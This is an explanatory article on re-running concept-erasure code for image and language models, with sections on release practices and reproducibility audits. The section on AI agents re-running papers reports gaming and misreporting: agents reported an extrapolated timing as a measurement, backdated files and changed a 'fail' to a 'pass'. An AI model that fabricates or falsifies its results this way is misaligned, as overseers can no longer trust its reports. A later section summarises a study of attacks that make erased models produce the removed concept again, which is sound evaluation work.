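# Re-running erasure code when the erased models were not published

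## Erased models, and what it takes to make one again

Concept erasure changes a trained generative model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity, a living painter's style or a celebrity's face. Most of the research deals with text-to-image models, which turn a written description (the prompt) into a picture, especially Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download. In language models, where the concept may be hazardous knowledge or private data, erasure is usually called unlearning. Researchers who propose an erasure method commonly publish its code, but not an erased model for every concept they report on. Anyone who wants to test a claim about an unpublished model must run the code to make that model again, which is much harder for some methods than for others.

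### What erasure changes

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from a grid of random numbers and removing noise. A neural network predicts the noise, a sampling routine subtracts some of it, and the two steps repeat, often about 50 times, until an image is left. Stable Diffusion does this in a compressed representation called the latent space. It has three parts: a text encoder that converts the prompt into vectors (embeddings), a network called the U-Net that predicts the noise, and a decoder that expands the finished latent into pixels.

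Text affects the image through the U-Net's cross-attention layers. Each of these layers multiplies the text embedding by two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, to get a key and a value. It compares the key with a query computed from the half-finished image and mixes in the value where the two match. Changing those matrices changes how a word affects the image, but the U-Net's other layers can still produce what the word describes if different wording prompts it.

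Several erasure methods also borrow a trick from ordinary generation, classifier-free guidance. At every step the U-Net makes one prediction with the prompt $c$ and one with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t,t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon(x_t,t)], \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

Here $x_t$ is the partly denoised image at step $t$, $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise and $\alpha$ is the guidance scale.

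A checkpoint is a saved file of a model's weights, and this U-Net has several hundred million of them. Most of the 2023 erasure papers used the Stable Diffusion 1.4 checkpoint as their base model, meaning the model before erasure. Erasing a concept from it produces a second checkpoint with the same architecture but different values for some of the weights.

The alternatives to erasure are weaker or take more compute. The first release of Stable Diffusion came with a filter against unsafe images, but users can switch it off because the code is public. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) report in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered images took 150,000 GPU-hours. When they tested it on the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, a nudity detector still found exposed body parts in 417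 pictures. The count was 796 for version 1.4 and 134 for their own erased model, which required no new training data.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) sorts erasure methods into those that fine-tune the weights, those that compute new weights with a formula, and those that intervene only while the model generates. Each kind takes different work to repeat.

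### Erased Stable Diffusion

The method of Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, is a fine-tuning method, and the only material it needs is the name of the concept. The user loads two copies of the base model, keeps one frozen and trains the other. The aim is a model that generates an image $x$ less often the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$:

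$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\,|\,x)^{\eta}}.$$

Bayes' rule, and a standard identity that links probabilities to noise predictions, turn this into a target for training:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon^*_{\text{empty}} - \eta\,\big(\epsilon^*_{\text{concept}} - \epsilon^*_{\text{empty}}\big).$$

In both formulas, $\theta^*$ or a bare asterisk marks the frozen original weights, and $\theta$ stands for the weights in training. $\epsilon^*_{\text{concept}}$ is the noise the frozen model predicts in the image $x_t$ at step $t$ when given the concept's name, $\epsilon^*_{\text{empty}}$ is its prediction for the same image with an empty prompt, and $\eta$ is the strength of the erasure. The new model should learn to predict $\epsilon_{\text{target}}$ when a prompt names the concept. The bracket gives what the concept's name adds to the prediction, and the target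 subtracts this from the empty-prompt prediction. This is the guidance formula with $\alpha$ set to $-\eta$, so training changes the weights to produce the effect that negative guidance would otherwise produce at generation time.

In each training step, the new model generates a half-finished image of the concept, the frozen model makes its two predictions on that image, and the optimiser adjusts $\theta$ to shrink the squared difference between the new model's prediction and the target. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which uses ESD as a baseline, writes this out as a squared-error loss. The meaning of the asterisk varies between papers. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) write $\theta^*$ for the new weights and $\theta$ for the old ones.

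The equation doesn't specify which layers to train, among other things. The variant ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the rest. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh with ESD-x, his style vanished from images prompted with his name, and other painters' styles hardly changed. ESD-u also removed traces of his style from other painters' styles. This wider effect is useful for erasing nudity, since many prompts that yield nude images never mention it. Someone working only from prose descriptions could easily train the wrong layers. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), a later paper with three of the same authors, describes ESD-u in one place as training only the cross-attention layers and in another as training everything else. Code can also divide the layers differently. In *train esd class*, a third party's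 adaptation of the ESD training script, the option for training the non-cross-attention layers also skips the time-embedding and output layers.

Raising the strength $\eta$ erases more but also does more damage. In the ESD paper, $\eta=1$ removed 83% of nudity cases and cut classification accuracy on images of ordinary objects by 7%. At $\eta=3$ the figures were 88% and 14%, and at $\eta=10$ they were 92% and 34%.

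The learning rate and the number of steps also differ between papers. Gandikota and colleagues trained for 1,000 updates, one image at a time, at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ with the Adam optimiser. (Their appendix gives "1000 epochs" for nudity and objects, but a method without a dataset has no epochs, so this presumably means updates too.) *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) includes ESD-x as a baseline, with 200 updates per erasure at $10^{-4}$. Both results are called ESD, but a reader has no grounds for assuming that they behave alike.

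Smaller settings appear only in the code, and somebody who works from the equation will not guess them. The adapted script generates its training images with a guidance scale of 3 and 50 sampling steps by default. It puts the object's name in the phrase "An image of ...", whereas the ESD paper used the bare class name. It also declares the learning rate to be a whole number, so a user who types a decimal on the command line gets an error and has to edit the file.

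Finally, the script sets no seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. At every update it draws a random noise level and a fresh grid of random starting noise, so two runs with identical settings end in different weights.

"The authors' code" may refer to more than one implementation. Users who follow a copy of the project's installation guide, *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, copy the ESD files over part of the original Stable Diffusion repository, download the base weights separately and edit the training script. The guide includes a warning that "the default argparser values must be changed". Gandikota and colleagues note that the online demo runs an updated implementation, not the codebase behind the publication, so a person who erases a concept through the demo has used official code but has not repeated the paper.

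### Unified Concept Editing

Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, involves no training for erasure. The user supplies a list $E$ of concepts to edit, a destination for each of them, and a list $P$ of concepts to preserve. To erase the painter Kelly McKernan, Gandikota and colleagues give "art" as the destination; for nudity they give an empty prompt. For each matrix $W^{\text{old}}$ that turns text into keys or values, they look for the matrix $W$ that minimises

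$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \|Wc_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \|Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2,$$

where $c_i$ and $c_j$ are text embeddings and $v_i^*$ is the old matrix's output for the destination. The left-hand sum moves each erased concept onto its destination. The other sum holds the preserved concepts where they were. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^T\Big)^{-1}.$$

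The calculation takes less than a minute. It has no learning rate, no number of steps and nothing for a seed to govern, so two people with the same base model and the same lists should get nearly the same weights, apart from rounding. (UCE can also reduce bias in how a model depicts professions. That use does involve chance, since the program generates images, measures the proportions and adjusts.)

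They should if they solve the same equation, but the printed formula is incomplete. It uses an inverse that exists only if the embeddings in the sums span the whole space, which has 768 dimensions in Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the UCE paper's experiments on objects, Gandikota and colleagues erased one class at a time, using the embedding of its name and an empty preserve list. That cannot span 768 dimensions, so their code must contain something that the formula lacks. *Empty SPACE* (2026) restates UCE with a third term that guarantees the inverse, and the UCE settings in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* include a regularisation weight of 0.5. A larger weight on such a term keeps the new matrix closer to the old one, so the weight is an input to record alongside the lists.

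The preserve list matters just as much, because erasing the same artists with a different preserve list makes a different edit. In the artist experiments, the authors erased some of 1,000 artists and preserved the rest. FID, which measures how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better), was 14.49 for the base model, 15.09 after 100 erasures and 72.40 after 500.

UCE has become a common baseline partly because it is easy to repeat. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes UCE on the grounds that it needs no retraining and works on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections.

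### Methods that need pictures or substitutes

Other recipes require material that the user must collect or generate if the authors have not published theirs or if the concept is new.

In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) overwrite the unwanted concept with a broader "anchor" concept, so that a prompt for Grumpy Cat, a famous pet, yields an ordinary cat. They ask ChatGPT for captions that contain the word "cat", keep 200 for training, and use the base model to generate 1,000 images from them. Then they replace "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the captions and train the model until its noise predictions for the altered captions match those for the originals. For a painter's style, the anchor is painting in general, and the 200 captions come from a search tool. The paper includes the exact request to ChatGPT, but repeating it is very unlikely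 to produce the same 200 captions.

When the authors took captions for Grumpy Cat from an open-source language model instead, they got similar scores (0.651 and 0.639) for how closely the images still matched the erased concept. This is mildly reassuring, but it is one check on one concept. Erasing a memorised training image takes more judgement, because the authors keep requesting paraphrases until they have five that reproduce the image less than 30% of the time, and then inspect them by hand.

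The training settings also vary here. Kumari and colleagues tried updating the cross-attention layers, the text embedding or the whole U-Net, each with its own learning rate. They trained the cross-attention version for 100 steps at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$, scaled by a batch size of 8. The 2026 paper on continual erasure also used 100 steps, but its learning rate was $10^{-4}$, several times higher than the scaled rate.

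*Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) works on attention maps, which record which parts of an image respond to which words. The method adds noise to reference images of the concept and trains the model to reduce the attention between those images and the concept's name. When the name is unclear or missing from the model's vocabulary, the method first learns a new embedding for the concept from pictures, which adds another training run to repeat. The published algorithm loops "until Concept forgotten" but gives no test for when that has happened. *Forget-Me-Not* reports that as few as 35 steps can suffice. Someone erasing a new concept has to judge by eye or invent a criterion, and may well stop at a different point than Zhang, Wang and colleagues would have.

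*Selective Amnesia* (Heng and Soh, 2023) needs the most preparation. It divides the data into a part to forget and a part to remember, and uses samples of both generated by the model instead of the original training set. The user picks substitute images for the forgotten concept. For the actor Brad Pitt, Heng and Soh used generated pictures of "a middle aged man" and, in another version, clowns. For nudity, they used "a person wearing clothes". Training simultaneously teaches the model to answer the forgotten prompts with the substitutes, replays generated samples of everything else, and penalises changes to weights that matter for the model's output. The penalty uses the Fisher information matrix, which estimates how sensitive the output is to each weight and takes a lot of computation for a diffusion model.

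These ingredients strongly affect the result. Heng and Soh erased the class "airplane" from a small model of everyday images. A classifier gave the model's pictures for that class an average airplane probability of 0.156 when the penalty coefficient was 10, and 0.700 when it was 1. When they left out the replayed samples, FID on the classes to remember rose from 9.08 to 126. A model rebuilt with a weaker penalty or too small a replay set could easily look like evidence against the method when the rebuilding was at fault.

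### Methods that leave the weights alone

Some erasure methods act only during generation, so there is no erased model to publish. A negative prompt changes the guidance formula by replacing the prediction for the empty prompt with the prediction for the unwanted concept, which steers the sampler away from that concept. Safe Latent Diffusion is a more elaborate version, with a safety term that varies from step to step and four presets from Weak to Max. Pham and colleagues include both among the seven erasure methods they examine, but note that neither modifies the weights.

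A re-run needs only the base model and the right generation settings, but the results can still differ. In the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues copied the published FID scores for Safe Latent Diffusion, 16.90 for the Medium preset and 18.76 for Max, and reported in a footnote that their own runs gave 18.71 and 25.29.

### Language models

Unlearning trains a language model on two bodies of text. It pushes the model away from the forget set, which represents what the model should lose, and holds it steady on the retain set, which represents what it should still do as well as before. The aims resemble those for image models. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, the project page of a method called ELM, lists ignorance of the erased concept, fluent text when a prompt mentions it, and intact general abilities. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for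 Diffusion Models* (2026) uses similar terms for an image method, which has a "forget anchor set" and a "retain anchor set" of short prompts. Repeating a language-model run requires both sets, but the owners of a forget set that contains hazardous material have a good reason to keep it private. Researchers sometimes fine-tune an ordinary model on invented facts first, so that they know exactly what it has to lose, and then make it unlearn some of them. If they do not publish the fine-tuned checkpoint, anyone who repeats the experiment must rebuild two models in a row, and any difference in the first carries over into the second.

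### Where a tested model came from

Pham and colleagues needed erased models from many authors for many concepts, and they got them in three ways. If an erased model was public, they used it. Such a model is a released checkpoint, like the erased weights that Gandikota and colleagues link to from the ESD project page. If only a script for the concept was public, they ran the code "as-is", which makes an as-is run. For the remaining concepts they modified the public code, which makes an adapted run. Adapted runs also include runs on a new dataset or a new base model. For example, *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a form of the ESD loss for flow-matching models, a newer kind of image generator that predicts a velocity where older ones predict noise.

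Provenance is the record of which of these a tested model was. The ESD script accepts any phrase as the concept, so a user can erase something new without changing the code. It still seems right to count this as an adapted run, since the authors never checked their settings on that concept. A model from an as-is or adapted run is a rebuilt model, and its fidelity is how closely it behaves like the one in the paper.

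An as-is run tries to reproduce a result, which means getting it again from the same code and data. Replicating a result means finding it again with new code or new data, and adapted runs are closer to this. For example, erasing a different celebrity with modified code tests whether the method generalises, but cannot confirm the figure in the original paper. Fields define these terms differently. The Association for Computing Machinery used them roughly the other way round until 2020, so older computer science papers may mean the opposite.

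| Recipe | What a re-run requires |
| --- | --- |
| ESD | Base model, wording of the concept, layers, strength, learning rate, steps, guidance for the training images, seed |
| UCE | Base model, lists of erased, destination and preserved concepts, weight of any extra term; no seed |
| Ablating Concepts | Base model, anchor concept, about 200 captions, 1,000 generated images, layers, learning rate, steps, seed |
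| Forget-Me-Not | Base model, reference images, sometimes a learned embedding, a rule for stopping, seed |
| Selective Amnesia | Base model, prompts to forget, substitute images, replayed samples, Fisher matrix, penalty coefficient, seed |
| Negative prompts, Safe Latent Diffusion | Base model and generation settings; no erased checkpoint exists |
| Language-model unlearning | Starting checkpoint, forget set, retain set, training settings, seed |

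## What authors of erasure papers release

Recent erasure papers usually come with code or a promise to release it, but much less often with the erased models. The evidence for this is patchy, and the most useful part comes from a team that recorded where it got each of its comparison models.

### Seven recent papers

A sample of seven papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrates the range of releases. Each paper proposes an erasure method for image models and includes a statement about what its authors release.

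Three of the methods train new weights. *FlowErase-RL* uses reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for generating images that a nudity detector does not flag and that match a harmless version of the prompt. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2026) introduces PAIR, which trains on pairs of pictures, one showing the concept and the other an edited copy without it. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) introduces TRuST.

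Three other methods are applied when an image is generated and leave the model's weights unchanged. *Differential Vector Erasure* (DVE; Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) corrects the model's predictions whenever they point towards the concept. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (EBSG; Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) uses example pictures and keywords to find the regions of an image that contain the concept and redirect them. *Semantic Surgery* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the concept from the prompt's embedding before generation starts. The seventh paper, *DSS* (2026), itemises the materials its authors provide.

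| Method | Erased weights | Code | Data | Settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlowErase-RL | Not released | Not released | Not released | Partly in the paper |
| PAIR | Not mentioned | Promised after publication | Promised after publication | In the paper |
| TRuST | Not mentioned | Anonymous repository; GitHub promised | Nudity images withheld | In the training scripts |
| DSS | Not listed | Provided with the submission | Prompt lists and processed datasets | In the instructions |
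| DVE | None exist | Public | None needed | In the paper |
| EBSG | None exist | Planned | Example packs planned | In the paper |
| Semantic Surgery | None exist | Public | None needed | In the paper |

None of the three teams that trained new weights mentions publishing them. FlowErase-RL is the hardest to test because its code isn't available either. The paper says it discloses everything needed to reproduce the main results, but it justifies this by citing its standard tasks and datasets and its list of evaluation metrics. These details help a reader measure an erased model more than make one. FlowErase-RL also acknowledges that its method takes a lot of computation and training time, so anyone who wants to check it must write the training code and then do a long training run.

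For PAIR, the data matter about as much as the code. Kim and colleagues generate images of the unwanted concept, keep those in which a classifier detects it, use an editing model to add clothes to the person or remove the object, and discard pairs in which the original and edited images differ too much in structure. Until they release the pairs, anyone who follows these steps will end up with different images.

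The table covers a convenience sample of papers with explicit release statements, so it can't give a release rate for the field. It records what authors state, which may differ from what their repositories contain. Duan (2025), in *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection*, noticed that some authors first publish part of their code and add the rest after users ask for it, so material listed as unreleased at submission may be available now.

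### The NeurIPS rule

Authors who submit to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, fill in a checklist, and several of the papers above include theirs. Under the item on reproducibility, authors who contribute a new algorithm should make clear how to reproduce it. Those who contribute a new model should offer either access to the model or a way to recreate it, for example with an open dataset or instructions for constructing one.

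An erasure paper usually presents an algorithm and uses erased models to demonstrate it, so its authors can satisfy this item without publishing a model. Even if a reviewer insisted that the erased model was the contribution, a working recipe for reproducing the model would satisfy the item.

Code is optional too. The next item asks whether the paper provides open access to data and code, and the guidelines accept "No" as an answer. Reviewers may not reject a paper simply because it lacks code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it would be for a new benchmark. Kim and colleagues answered "No" and promised code and data after publication. *FlowErase-RL* also answered "No", explaining, "Haven't provide code." A "No" can therefore mean either that code is promised or that it is simply not provided, and only the justification shows which. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues answered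 "Yes" and linked to a repository.

Other checklists have a similar emphasis. The checklist in *ReTrack* (2025), a paper on making diffusion models forget particular training images, lists source code as optional. Its item on reproducing the main results covers code, data and instructions but doesn't mention trained models. The authors answered "Yes" to both items.

This rule seems reasonable for judging whether an algorithm works in general, but less so for checking a claim about a particular model. A released checkpoint is the model the authors measured, while re-running their code may produce only a similar one.

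### Where testers get their models

People who compare erasure methods need a model for every method and concept, and they occasionally report how they got them. *EraseFlow* (2025), which proposes another erasure method, does this in a table covering six earlier methods that change weights and four tasks: nudity, Van Gogh, Caravaggio, and a group of narrow concepts (winged horses, Nike shoes and Coca-Cola bottles). Of the 24 combinations, the team used the original authors' models for three and used the official repositories to train its own for the other 21.

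For the two most popular targets, the team used released checkpoints in 3 of 12 cases: the nudity models from MACE and AdvUnlearn, and AdvUnlearn's Van Gogh model. It used none for the other targets.

The 21 is not a count of missing checkpoints, since ESD's project page links to erased weights and the EraseFlow team still trained all of its own ESD models. Rebuilding may have been more convenient, particularly for a method as quick as UCE. There is also little reason to expect that a 2023 method was released with a model that had Coca-Cola bottles erased.

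Most early methods target Stable Diffusion, while recent papers often use FLUX, which has a different architecture, so older methods have to be adapted before they can be run on it. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues compared DVE with older methods adapted to FLUX, and for some of these they used conversion code from the repository of a different method, EraseAnything. A poor score for such a baseline could come from the method or from the conversion, and there may be no original FLUX model to compare it with.

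Some researchers do publish weights on a larger scale. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested seven erasure methods on 13 concepts with more than 100,000 generated images. Their project page links to a collection on the hosting site Hugging Face labelled "SD 1.4 and Classifier Weights", presumably the erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the classifier they used for probing. Two of the authors, Gandikota and Bau, also helped to develop ESD and UCE, two of the methods tested. The models may not be the ones used in the original papers, but later testers can start from the same files.

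### Why the weights stay unpublished

None of the seven papers gives a reason for not publishing erased weights. The explanations below are inferred from how the methods work and from what authors say about other material.

The number of models may be one reason erased models go unpublished. Most erasure experiments produce a separate model for each concept. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses ten edited models in a single experiment, one for each class of objects in a standard image dataset. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026), a study of what erased weights reveal, compares four methods at three sizes of erased set, with 50 checkpoints for each combination, or 600 in all. At four bytes per weight, a network with several hundred million weights takes up a few gigabytes, so those 600 checkpoints would take up more than a terabyte.

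Storage can't be the whole explanation, though. UCE and ESD-x change only the cross-attention layers, which their authors could publish alone. PAIR trains low-rank adapters, which are pairs of thin matrices whose product adjusts a much larger one, and these files should be small. A single nudity model per paper would also take little storage, and nudity is the concept where a safety claim matters most.

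Licences are another possible obstacle, because an erased checkpoint is mostly somebody else's model. Kil and colleagues list the terms for everything they used, including a non-commercial licence for FLUX.1-dev and separate ones for two versions of Stable Diffusion, and state that they do not redistribute third-party assets. Their policy applies to base models and datasets, because they have no erased weights to release. Licensing may make other authors cautious about releasing theirs.

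Papers cite fear of misuse only as a reason to withhold data. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* withholds its sample images of nudity "for safety reasons" but provides the training and evaluation scripts. *FlowErase-RL* describes its work as defensive in the safeguards section of the NeurIPS checklist and reports no risk of misuse. Fear of misuse would be a weak reason to withhold an image model's weights, since anyone who wants nude images can download the unerased base model. It is a better reason for language models whose original weights are private.

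Published weights can also reveal what was erased from a model. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* presents TRACER, a program that examines the traces an erasure leaves in a model's weights and ranks a list of candidate names by how much of the trace each one accounts for. For every method and set size in the main test, it identified the exact set of erased objects in at least 94% of the image models, without generating any images. It can only identify names on the candidate list. Revealing that Van Gogh was erased matters little, but a company that erases a private person at that person's request might prefer not to publish weights that reveal the name. No author in the sample mentions this concern.

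Hosts sometimes withdraw base models. Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024, although other copies are still available. Such withdrawals could make authors hesitate to post derivatives, but none of them says so. They also make published weights more valuable, because erasure code is useless without the base model it requires.

### When the paper and the code disagree

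Code can replace unpublished weights only if running it produces the model the paper describes. Audits of related fields suggest that it often doesn't, at least on the first attempt.

Duan looked at seven papers, published between 2023 and 2025, on telling generated images from real ones. Duan drew on the papers, discussions in their code repositories and later work that cited them. One paper had no released code, and another had only training code. The other five had complete releases, some with trained models. For four of the seven, someone had tried to reproduce the results and got different ones. Discussions with the original authors explained three of these discrepancies, and the fourth remained unresolved.

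In one of the explained cases, users had prepared the images differently from the authors, and their results matched the paper once they added the missing steps. Duan's own experiments show how much image preparation can matter. A detector trained on ordinary photographs and generated counterparts recognised 92.1% of uncompressed photographs as real. When Duan compressed the training photographs as JPEG files but left the counterparts uncompressed, the detector recognised only 26.6%, because it had learned to treat compression as the mark of a real photograph. Seven papers is a very small sample, and popular papers attract more complaints because more people run their code, so "four of seven" is not an error rate. Encouragingly, talking to the authors usually settled the matter.

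In *ReproBridge*, a much larger audit of machine learning in general, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) started with 742 highlighted papers from the 2026 ICML conference, of which 241 had code and were not purely theoretical. They drew 50 of these at random and dropped 14 because of missing code or files, excessive computing needs or dependence on closed models. Five people, each using a coding agent, then independently tried to reproduce 1,463 results from the other 36 papers.

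They describe a reproduced measurement $Y$ as

$$Y = \mu + D + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu$ is the average result of running the experiment as the paper specifies it, $D$ is the shift caused by doing something different, and $\varepsilon$ is chance variation between runs. Repeating a run many times averages out $\varepsilon$ and leaves $D$ untouched. Someone who trains ESD on the wrong layers with twenty seeds will get a precise estimate for the wrong model.

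The team counted a result as reproduced if the published figure was within about three standard deviations of the mean of the five attempts, or within 1% of that mean, whichever was wider. By this standard, 1,029 results (70.3%) passed. Another 183 ran but gave incompatible numbers. Missing files, broken dependencies and faulty code blocked 186, and 65 needed more computing power or access than the team had. These figures cover only papers that had already passed the selection, so they overstate reproducibility for the conference as a whole.

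Separately, Wang and colleagues had AI agents compare the papers with their code without running anything. The agents listed what each paper required, found the corresponding code, and noted any conflict. They counted a conflict as a contradiction only if the code did something different from what the paper explicitly stated. They found 238 contradictions, affecting 669 results. This count did not include 44 missing implementations and 11 cases where the paper gave no details. Hyperparameters and training objectives accounted for 41 contradictions each, and data for 40.

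In one example, the paper gives a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and the code uses $10^{-3}$. In another, involving a diffusion model, the code squares a distance that the paper leaves unsquared, which gives large errors more weight in training. Wang and colleagues warn that the 238 findings are not "human-validated error rates", and that measuring the effect of any one would take a controlled experiment. The agents' severity ratings are also only judgements. Still, a mismatched learning rate is easy to confirm by comparing the paper with the code.

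When a paper and its code conflict, Wang and colleagues follow the paper. An as-is run uses the code, which is the better guide to the authors' actual model if the public version is the one they ran. Sometimes they ran a different version. For a paper on a method called HELIX, the released settings did not match the published architecture, but those in an older revision of the repository did. Using the older settings reduced the error on one task from 0.153 to 0.130, which was within the range of the five human attempts. A record of an as-is run should therefore include the exact code revision.

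### AI agents that re-run papers

Few reviewers have time to rebuild a model, but coding agents can now do much of the work. Wang and colleagues gave four AI models 1,029 results that people had reproduced, with up to 24 hours and eight high-end GPUs per paper. Working from the authors' raw code, the agents reproduced 76.4% of the results on average, from 67.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 89.2% for Opus 5. Model fees were roughly $11 per paper for Gemini 3.8 Flash and $97 for Opus 5, excluding GPU costs. The test set excludes results that the human team failed to reproduce, so these rates don't measure how well agents handle harder cases.

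A better package helped a lot. An agent first worked through each paper and produced repaired code, a tested software environment, scripts that launch each experiment, and a guide to the choices it had made. New agents given this package succeeded on 92.6% of the results, and weaker models did nearly as well as the strongest. In a smaller trial, removing any one of the four parts lowered the success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points. Preparing a package cost about $140 in model fees per paper, cheap enough that authors who won't publish weights could reasonably publish one.

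The gain was smaller on CORE-Bench Hard, an older test in which an agent runs published research code and answers questions about the output. The success rate was 62.2% with raw code, 73.3% with the package, and 68.9% with patched code and a log of fixes from another tool, VERITAS. The agent in that comparison was the older Sonnet 4.5.

Agents also supply parts that the authors left out. One release contained a new optimiser but no program for the language-model experiments in the paper. The agent that built the package added 6,346 lines of code, and a later agent used them to reproduce all 18 missing results. Most of the experiment was therefore the agent's own reconstruction, so an erasure model made this way would be a less reliable stand-in for the original than one from an as-is run.

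A matching number is not enough evidence that an agent did the work. In the first round with raw code, an automated auditor rejected 173 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 869 numerical matches and 43 of Opus 5's 961, for faults such as copying a value or computing the wrong statistic. Two people checked a sample of 818 outcomes and judged 39 invalid. The auditor had caught 31 of those and wrongly flagged four valid outcomes.

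Some of the faults look like tampering. One agent timed a training run on part of a dataset, scaled up the result and reported the estimate of 206 seconds as a measurement. The real measurement was 32.5 seconds, and the measured times would also have passed. In another case the scores were genuine, but the records contained backdated files and a "fail" changed to a "pass".

The agents could see the published figures throughout, which gave them a target but also an incentive to force a match. An adapted run that erases a new concept has no published figure to aim for or check against, so a tester who delegates the run has to rely on the logs, the exact code and the saved checkpoint.

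## A 2023 test of seven methods that rebuilt most of its erased models

Pham and colleagues tested whether erasure removes a concept from a model or only stops the model from responding to the concept's name. Their test requires the erased model's weights, and few of the models they needed were public. They rebuilt the others and recorded how, so a reader can trace almost every result to a released checkpoint or to an as-is or adapted run of the erasure code. In several cases, what a result means depends on where the model came from.

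### The design

The study covers every erasure method for Stable Diffusion that the team knew of by 19 September 2023. Five of these change the model's weights: ESD, UCE, Selective Amnesia, Forget-Me-Not and Ablating Concepts. The other two are negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion. The first version of the study covered five methods, according to its project page, *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Models*, by Pham, Marshall and colleagues. The team later added UCE and Ablating Concepts, and published the final paper in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

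The team used Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the base model throughout. They erased six art styles, ten kinds of object, two actors (Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie) and nudity. They measured each erased model with ordinary prompts and again after the test, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and searches for unusual inputs that make it produce the erased concept.

For each object, they generated 500 images with the prompt "A photo of a" and the object's name, and counted how often ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, ranked that object first. For each actor, they generated 500 images and checked them with Giphy's celebrity detector. For nudity, they used the I2P prompts and the NudeNet detector. Art styles needed human judges, so 50 people each gave 96 ratings, from 1 to 5, of how confident they were that an image had the same style as five real works.

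This kind of test would be misleading if it could make a model draw things it had never learned. The team checked this with four film characters. The test worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099, who are rare or absent in Stable Diffusion's training data, than for Sonic and Miles Morales, who appear in it many times. The team also trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving the zeros out of one, and the test again did worse on the missing digit. The evidence from these controls is sample pictures rather than scores, but it supports the view that a concept which comes back strongly was still in the weights.

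### Where each model came from

Pham and colleagues' stated rule was to use released models "wherever possible" and to run the code as is for the rest. Only their notes on individual methods show that they also adapted the code for some runs.

| Method | Art style | Object | Identity | Nudity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | Released | As-is | Adapted | Released |
| UCE | As-is | As-is | Adapted | As-is |
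| Selective Amnesia | Adapted | Adapted | As-is | As-is |
| Forget-Me-Not | Adapted | Adapted | Adapted (script existed) | Adapted |
| Ablating Concepts | As-is | Adapted (script existed) | Adapted | Adapted |

Of the 20 combinations, 2 used released checkpoints, 7 were as-is runs and 11 were adapted runs. The adapted runs include Forget-Me-Not on identities and Ablating Concepts on objects. Forget-Me-Not published a script for identities and Ablating Concepts published one for objects, but the training details in the appendix show that Pham and colleagues altered both recipes. The preprint and the ICLR paper agree on these details. Someone who reads only the descriptions of the methods would count both as as-is runs, which would give 9 as-is runs and 9 adapted runs.

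For Ablating Concepts, the team ran the object script with kangaroos as the anchor. The original method uses an anchor that is broader than the erased concept or similar to it, and kangaroos are neither for an object such as a church. This choice let the team use the same anchor for all ten objects and for three different methods, but the object results come from a variant that Kumari and colleagues did not propose.

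Pham and colleagues made larger changes to Forget-Me-Not. They report that its paper gives no training details, so they adjusted the learning rate and the number of epochs until the erasure looked effective. For identities, they used 120 epochs at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$. They describe the method as fine-tuning the cross-attention layers, but they trained the other layers for everything except art styles.

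The reference images are more puzzling. In the algorithm Pham and colleagues print, they are pictures of the concept to forget, but in the appendix they are generated photographs of kangaroos for objects and of middle-aged people for actors. If the appendix is accurate, the training weakened the link between the word "church" and pictures of kangaroos, and it is unclear why that would make a model forget churches. The wording may be loose, and the team's code would settle the question. Either way, there is less reason to think the rebuilt models represent the original for Forget-Me-Not than for any other method.

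Other adaptations were minor. To erase actors, the team trained ESD with the settings for objects. They ran the UCE script without the term that protects other concepts, but the original UCE experiments on erasing objects had also left the preserve list empty. The label "adapted" therefore covers changes ranging from a new name in an old script to different layers and training images.

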